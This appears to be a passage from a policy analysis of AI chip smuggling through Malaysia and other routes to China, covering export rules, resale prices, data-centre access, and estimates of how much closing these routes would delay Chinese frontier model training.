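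The totals of $3.8 billion and $0.6 billion that Juniewicz compared are too broad for this test because they combine 18 months before the rule with less than six months after it. If smuggling servers at a steady rate would have produced a $3.2 billion gap over the two years, stopping entirely on 14 July would still have left a gap of about $2.5 billion.

Monthly figures would show the timing, but they could mislead because the rule gave exporters a new reason to lie on their forms. An exporter who has no permit and truthfully names China as the destination now creates evidence of a Malaysian offence. If exporters responded by calling their servers "components", the gap would widen even if the number of chips crossing the border stayed the same.

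At least some smugglers were not deterred. In June and October 2026, Malaysian officers seized servers that had been shipped under false descriptions. A customs official told The Straits Times that the June shipment listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions.

WireScreen found that Runli Tech, a reseller in Foshan, southern China, advertised 80 B300 servers on Telegram on 12 October. Runli Tech said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them to Hong Kong, and then to Russia or any other country. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 640 chips, more than in either seizure. Runli Tech may not have had the servers, but it evidently didn't expect the permit rule to put customers off.

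Malaysia's government doesn't seem to know how well the rule has worked. Sixteen months after the rule took effect, the trade ministry said it was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose their end users. So although officials have a list of the chips that left with a permit, they have no record of which chips should still be in the country.

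### Did the trade move elsewhere?

Smugglers were using several countries before Malaysia acted, so finding chips on another route today doesn't show that the rule diverted them there. The company in the Supermicro case, reportedly based in Bangkok, had been buying servers since 2024. C4ADS traced shipments that went through Vietnam and India between 2023 and 2025, and some of those may also predate the rule.

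Indonesia is a better candidate for displacement. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the average value of a server from Malaysia and Indonesia jumped in 2026 to between $350,000 and $450,000. They argue that only AI servers cost that much, and that their true price must be higher because the average includes cheaper, ordinary servers. But part of the jump comes from newer chips. A server with eight H100s costs roughly $270,000 and one with B300s about $550,000, so the average could have doubled even if the number of servers hadn't grown.

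They put the value of the trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 per server, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If the chips were all Blackwells, they would equal 550,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 and eleven times Grunewald's forecast for 2026.

That conversion is probably too high. The $11 billion may include lawful H200s, though 40,000 of them at $27,000 each would account for only a tenth of it. Chinese importers may also have declared servers at resale prices. At $1 million per server, $11 billion would buy 88,000 chips, or 220,000 H100e. Even at that price, Grunewald's 50,000 H100e would be right only if three quarters of the trade were something other than smuggled AI servers. If the $11 billion is accurate, the forecast looks too low.

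Nanos and colleagues also found that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. This comparison can detect Taiwanese-built servers that passed through any third country, including those the Malaysian gap misses. The ratio is so large partly because Taiwan sends few servers directly to China and because ordinary servers also go through Hong Kong. It is therefore a poor measure of the amount of smuggling, but smugglers could not easily distort a monthly version by switching countries.

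The same analysts believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, but the supporting figures are in data they sell. If they are right, a crackdown in Southeast Asia would leave the main route open.

### What resale prices suggest

Most recent price reports concern servers with eight B300s. The Next Web (2026) gives Reuters' figures for late 2025 and April 2026 and puts the US list price at around $550,000. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* gives a Financial Times figure, probably from mid-2026. The later prices come from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

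| Date of report or price | Price of a B300 server in China | Price per H100e | Multiple of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $29,000 | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $50,000 | 1.8 |
| Around mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $55,000 | 2.0 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $140,000 | 5.1 |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | $170,000 | 6.2 |
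| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | $150,000 | 5.5 |

The first row is the most useful for judging Malaysia's rule. Several months after the rule took effect, Chinese buyers were paying almost no premium for a B300 server, which suggests that smuggled Blackwells were plentiful. The three H100 orders that brokers described to reporters came to about $50,000 a chip, so computing power on the resale market had become cheaper.

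A price rise can mean that fewer chips are arriving or that more people want them. If Chinese buyers spent the same total on smuggled servers in November 2026 as a year earlier, then at five times the price they would have got a fifth as many, and enforcement would have succeeded in reducing the flow. If they spent five times as much, they would have got the same number, and smugglers would have made far more money.

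Rents help a little to separate the two. The rent for B300s in China rose by almost 10% after mid-November, 方 reports, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Higher demand for AI everywhere would have raised rents in both countries. The shortage in China also began before November. Moonshot agreed in August to pay 350% more than the American rate for B300s in Qingyang, according to the loan documents that the company disputes.

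The price of a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, also roughly tripled, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Buyers who can't get new chips bid for old ones, and resellers in Shenzhen have been steering customers towards A100s, H100s and H200s because they have no B300s left.

A quoted price for a sold-out server is weak evidence, because buyers may not have paid it. Accounts also conflict on how many B300s are available. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands went up for sale after the new American rule in November, and that the company GPU Mart credits the rule for a surge in sales. A Shenzhen vendor said he also sells to Russians and Iranians, so some of the chips on this market may never be used in China.

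### Arrests and legal sales

Almost every enforcement step coincided with a change in what Chinese companies could buy legally. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's police arrested several people in early 2025 over Dell and Supermicro servers shipped to Malaysia. Smuggling then appears to have grown, with more than $1 billion worth of chips reaching China between April and July. But the United States had just blocked H20 sales to China, and buyers who lost their main legal supply turned to smugglers. The arrests may have limited the increase.

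Malaysia's permit rule took effect in the same month that the United States agreed to reopen H20 sales. That decision seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch says it is unclear whether demand recovered. Any fall in smuggling through Malaysia that summer could have come from either the permit rule or the H20 decision. Comparing routes would help, because legal H20s should reduce smuggling through every country, while a Malaysian permit should reduce it mainly through Malaysia.

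The evidence is best for March 2026. Federal agents arrested Supermicro's co-founder on 19 March. Within a week they had arrested three more people, accused of using false certificates to order 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British research institute BISI. At eight chips per server, the order was for 6,000 chips. Four industry sources told Reuters that B300 prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure (reported in The Standard).

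The same sources also gave strong demand as a reason. Chinese customs had meanwhile frozen imports of US-approved chips, so the few H200s that Grunewald thinks arrived did little to draw buyers away from smugglers. The arrests probably reduced supply, given the timing and what the traders said, but prices can't show by how much.

The biggest price rise came later, between the middle of 2026 and 9 November. Buyers may have expected the American rule on remote access, which BIS released the following week. Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, which would have pushed some Chinese customers from renting abroad to buying smuggled servers at home.

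### The American rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first to target both offshore routes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Qualifying buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report sales to them. Morrison Foerster say BIS chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. India and Japan are not among them, although smugglers have reportedly used or tried to use both.

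The second part of the rule requires a licence, anywhere in the world, to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100's is about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s is about fifty times the limit.

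BIS adds linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among them. The control also covers chips already abroad if their owner later switches them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The exclusion for American buyers has a limited effect. A company such as Oracle may not need a country licence to bring chips into Malaysia, but it would still need one if it planned to rent a large cluster to ByteDance. An exception for some commercial recommender systems, the kind of software that picks videos for TikTok users, could protect part of that business. The licence requirement covers only exports and transfers abroad, so chips that never leave the United States are a larger gap. Nanos and colleagues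 point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

Suppliers acted faster than regulators. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Halting these deliveries would reduce the supply available to smugglers, whatever BIS decides about licences.

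But the rule could increase smuggling for a while. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A B300 server that an operator can no longer rent out in Malaysia is worth five times the American price in Shenzhen. Each server smuggled this way would move from the remote-access total to the smuggling total, leaving China's combined computing power unchanged. However, on the day the rule took effect, Runli Tech warned its Russian customers that they might no longer be able to get servers out of Malaysia or Hong Kong legally, according to WireScreen.

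### Costs and doubts

The crackdown hurt Malaysia's data-centre industry before the rule existed. By 13 November, bankers had told Teoh that lenders had stopped about half of all financing deals for new data centres and expected delays of up to six months. Data centres had accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed.

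The industry is exposed because about half of its capacity, by its own estimate, serves the Chinese market. Some of the stalled projects would have housed lawful clusters for other customers, so the fall in lending is a poor measure of how much computing power China has lost.

The Malaysian government has promised to cooperate but has sent mixed messages. On 10 November the trade minister said that Megaspeed's local affiliate was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. On the day the American rule took effect, a deputy minister announced a review of whether chips had left the country illegally (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Singapore has complained that the United States gave it "limited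 information or assistance" in its own 2025 investigation. Both governments would be more useful if American investigators sent them serial numbers and sales records.

BIS may also struggle to enforce what it has announced. It must now review shipments to five more countries and judge who uses data centres worldwide. Two years after its inspectors found boxed chips at a Megaspeed site, prosecutors had charged nobody over the company's own purchases. BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations, and the wording suggests that the White House wanted others in charge.

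Operators and their lawyers have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster expects the main points of dispute to be the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. An operator with one large Chinese tenant and many small ones may not know whether it is above the threshold. A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use.

### What location tracking would add to the count

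Senator Cotton's office asked the Commerce Department in October 2025 to test anti-diversion software on chips shipped to Malaysia. A year later, Nvidia was expanding its own chip tracking in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg story that Grunewald cites. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its response to a trusted server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

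The main benefit of tracking for researchers would be a better detection rate. If Nvidia sold 100,000 trackable chips in Malaysia and 95,000 were confirmed to be there, at most 5,000 could be in China. That count would replace Epoch's analogy to tax evasion, at least for those chips. But the 5,000 could also be in boxes, switched off or broken, so someone would still have to visit the warehouses. Tracking would not cover older chips without the software, and it would not detect a company in Beijing using chips in Johor remotely.

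## How much would closing the offshore routes slow Chinese frontier training?

Closing the smuggling routes would probably set back China's computing power by one to eight months' growth over the first year. Cutting off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would set it back further, and sooner. Chinese models would be delayed less, perhaps by one to three months at first, because training one frontier model takes only a small part of the chips China already has.

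### A formula for the delay

A rough estimate needs only two numbers, the share of computing power lost and the time the total takes to double:

delay = doubling time × log2(computing power before ÷ computing power after)

A developer that loses half its chips loses one doubling of computing power. If that power doubles every nine months, the developer needs nine months to recover. Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates put smuggled chips at 20%, 35% and 57% of the stock inside China at the end of 2025. On the same logarithmic scale, losing those shares would set a developer back about 3, 6 and 11 months.

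The nine-month doubling time is an assumption, and the delay is proportional to it. The size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. China's stock is growing far more slowly. It was roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Grunewald forecasts an increase of about 800,000 in 2026. At that pace the stock would take about 25 months to double, and losing 35% of it would cause a 15-month delay.

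### New chips and rented chips

The formula overstates the effect of a crackdown on smuggling because a crackdown stops new chips but leaves the earlier ones running. In the first year, China would lose only the smuggled share of that year's supply. If that share were 10%, China would lose about a tenth of a year's growth, or a little over a month. If supply stayed flat, each further year would add another month. If supply kept doubling every nine months, the delay would level off at about six weeks.

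Sources disagree on how much of China's new AI chip supply is smuggled. Grunewald's forecast for 2026 is about 6% to 15%, in which case stopping all smuggling would delay frontier training by one or two months. If smuggling continued at Epoch's median pace for 2025, the share would be more than 60% and the delay seven or eight months. Both delays would require stopping every smuggled chip, which no crackdown is likely to do.

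Rented chips are different because a Chinese customer can lose them as soon as a contract ends. They make up about 25% of the computing power available to Chinese companies by King's lower limit, and about 36% by ChinaTalk's median. Losing them would set Chinese frontier training back four to six months with a nine-month doubling time, or 10 to 16 months with a 25-month one. The actual loss would be smaller, since the November 2026 rule doesn't cover small customers or chips that stay in the United States.

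### What one training run needs

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the number of chips it needs is:

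10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 990 × 10^12 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

That is 11% of Epoch's low estimate for smuggling and 5% of its median. A developer willing to wait 180 days would need only 16,000 chips. Even the strictest realistic enforcement would leave China with enough chips for a run of this size.

The known Chinese runs are smaller still. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's final run used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, or 5,000 to 7,500 H100e.

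However, Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and the strongest ones may have needed more computation. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov considers a case in which Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take around 1.5 × 10^27. On the same assumptions as before, those runs would need about 97,000 and 490,000 H100s. Nesov is guessing from outside the company, but if his second figure is even roughly right, the next generation of models could require more chips in one place than any site in China has.

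### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

Leading developers have far more chips than a final training run requires. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, based on the electric power OpenAI reports for its data centres. A run on 32,000 H100s would use about 2% of that capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). By comparison, renting 32,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $138 million.

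Much of the rest goes to experiments and to serving users. Researchers need experiments to learn which ideas work, so fewer chips mean slower progress even if the final training run goes ahead as planned. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, a developer that loses 35% of its research chips but keeps all its staff progresses about 18% more slowly, losing about two months of progress a year.

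The loss could be much worse, because a company would not cut everything equally. A company with 100,000 H100e might use 30,000 for its final training run, 30,000 to serve users and 40,000 for experiments. If it lost 35,000 and protected the run and the users, it would have only 5,000 left for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, its progress would fall to about 39% of the earlier rate, so it would lose about seven months of progress over a year. The model's exponents are assumed, and nobody has measured them for a Chinese company, but the example shows why the small size of a final run is a poor guide to the harm.

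Reinforcement learning also competes for chips. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The gains can be large without any improvement in the underlying model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical results from the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Generating the attempts is inference, so a company with too few chips to serve its customers will struggle to spare any for reinforcement learning.

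Chinese developers have described this constraint. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of leading closed models because it had less training compute. So a general shortage can shrink the final training run too, even when the country has plenty of chips for one.

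Prices support such statements, though they can also serve as excuses for a weaker product. Sellers ask more than five times the American price for a B300 server, which they could hardly do if Chinese companies had enough chips. Money may also limit the smaller developers. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. They therefore could not match American chip fleets even at American prices.

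### Could smuggled chips form one large cluster?

A developer wants the chips for a training run to be in one building or on one campus, but smuggled chips tend to arrive in small batches for many buyers. The orders that brokers described to reporters ranged from 2,000 to 4,800 chips. The big exception is the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment, or about 29,000 H100e, which allegedly went to China within a few weeks. One buyer with all of them could finish a 10^26 run in about 100 days, but Bloomberg's sources spoke of several customers. There is no public evidence of a cluster of tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

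There is good evidence that China has a cluster that large made of Huawei chips. Cottier and Bye estimated the power capacity of each building at Huawei's Horinger campus by counting cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the racks. Their estimate is 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

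Horinger could complete a 10^26 run in 36 days if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, or in 72 days at 20%. The campus probably serves many customers, and keeping 100,000 Ascends working together would be hard. Still, this one site has enough rated capacity to train a model on the scale of most Claude models of 2026 without any smuggled chips.

Horinger reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, two years after a Google site in Epoch AI's data had 80,000. The delay formula gives a similar lag of about 27 months. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has 14 times Horinger's capacity, which is 3.8 doublings at seven months each.

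The largest cluster a Chinese company can use may be the one Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia. If it has the 625,000 H100e that Grunewald's figure implies, it is nearly eight times the size of Horinger. A training run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations would take about 70 days there, compared with a year and a half at Horinger. Remote access therefore matters much more than smuggling for the largest future runs.

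### Huawei chips and licensed H200s

Chinese companies can replace some of the lost chips with Huawei's, which no longer look expensive compared with smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e with the buildings included. A smuggled B300 server cost about $29,000 per H100e in late 2025 but around $150,000 a year later. Even if Huawei's chips do only half as much useful work as their ratings suggest, they now cost about the same as smuggled Blackwells for the same work. Huawei's chips also use about three times as much power per H100e as the Nvidia servers in the Supermicro case, but China has plenty of electricity.

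Supply is the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. It also projects that the Horinger site will grow to only 141,000 H100e over the 18 months to early 2028. The world's largest site would grow almost sixfold in that time if it kept doubling every seven months.

Huawei may be producing more chips than forecast for 2026. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, while ChinaTalk counted 650,000 by the end of 2025. If both are right, Huawei sold the equivalent of about 195,000 H100s in three months, which is most of the annual output the Institute for Progress implied for all Chinese factories. Alternatively, Epoch may have since raised its figures for earlier years.

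Smaller Chinese chipmakers are improving too. Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Companies choose which metrics to publish, though, and a fast chip helps developers little until the company can mass-produce it.

Licensed H200s could replace smuggled chips much faster. Grunewald thinks roughly 40,000 have entered China, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 73 days if one developer had them all. The January 2026 rule could allow up to a million H200s, about twice Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled in 2025. The United States could therefore close every smuggling route and still supply more computing power than it had stopped. So far the Chinese government has prevented this by holding up imports.

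### Better algorithms and copied answers

Developers also need fewer chips over time to reach a given level of performance. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs, though he said computing power remains an important basis for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

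Better algorithms shorten the delay from losing chips. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. If Chinese developers gained that much every year and their chips doubled every nine months, their effective computing power would double roughly every four months. Losing 35% of their chips would then delay them by less than three months instead of almost six. But American developers also have these methods and can apply them to more chips, so better algorithms help China reach a fixed level of capability more than they help it catch up. Finding new algorithms also takes experiments, which a chip shortage would reduce most.

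A developer can avoid some of that work through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, that is 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used for V3. Even that small amount can be valuable, because it shows a model how to solve problems that it would otherwise have to work out by compute-intensive trial and error. Closing the chip routes would not stop distillation. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it helps a developer follow the leaders and does little to help it overtake them.

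### How far behind are Chinese models?

A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Some analysts thought Kimi K3 could reduce the gap to "weeks" (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in performance instead, and found it had shrunk to 6% in June 2026 from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

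The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. In a British and American study of hacking ability in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Scores on general benchmarks also cluster near the top, so a 3% gap may understate the difference on hard tasks. All these comparisons use released models, but American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

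Even so, Chinese models lag by only about four months, even though the largest domestic cluster lags by about two years. If that ratio of one to six held for further losses, a six-month setback in computing power would delay Chinese models by about a month, and a 16-month setback would delay them by less than three. This estimate is crude because the four-month lag already reflects help from smuggled and rented chips, and Chinese models might fall behind faster without them. The effect of cancelled experiments would also take a year or more to appear.

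### Are the leaks worth closing?

Grunewald and CNAS think the leaks are big enough to weaken the controls but haven't defeated them. The distribution of chips supports this view. The United States has about seven times China's share of the AI computing power added since 2022, so the gap remains very large despite smuggling. If smuggled and rented chips are half of what Chinese companies can use, closing both routes would roughly double that gap.

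Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. The Chinese government's reluctance to admit H20s and H200s fits his argument, since it evidently wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Closing the smuggling routes would push more buyers towards Huawei. But if memory supply limits Huawei's output, more orders can't raise it much in the next year or two. They could still pay for research and factories that matter later, so Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2027 models.

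Others think too few chips are smuggled to matter, and their best evidence is Anthropic's disclosure. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because a developer could train a strong model on a cluster small enough to escape notice. The same reasoning applies to export controls meant to keep China from ever training a model at a given level. It is a much weaker argument against controls meant to keep China behind, because the leading developers use the rest of their chips to find the next improvement and to run many copies of their existing models.
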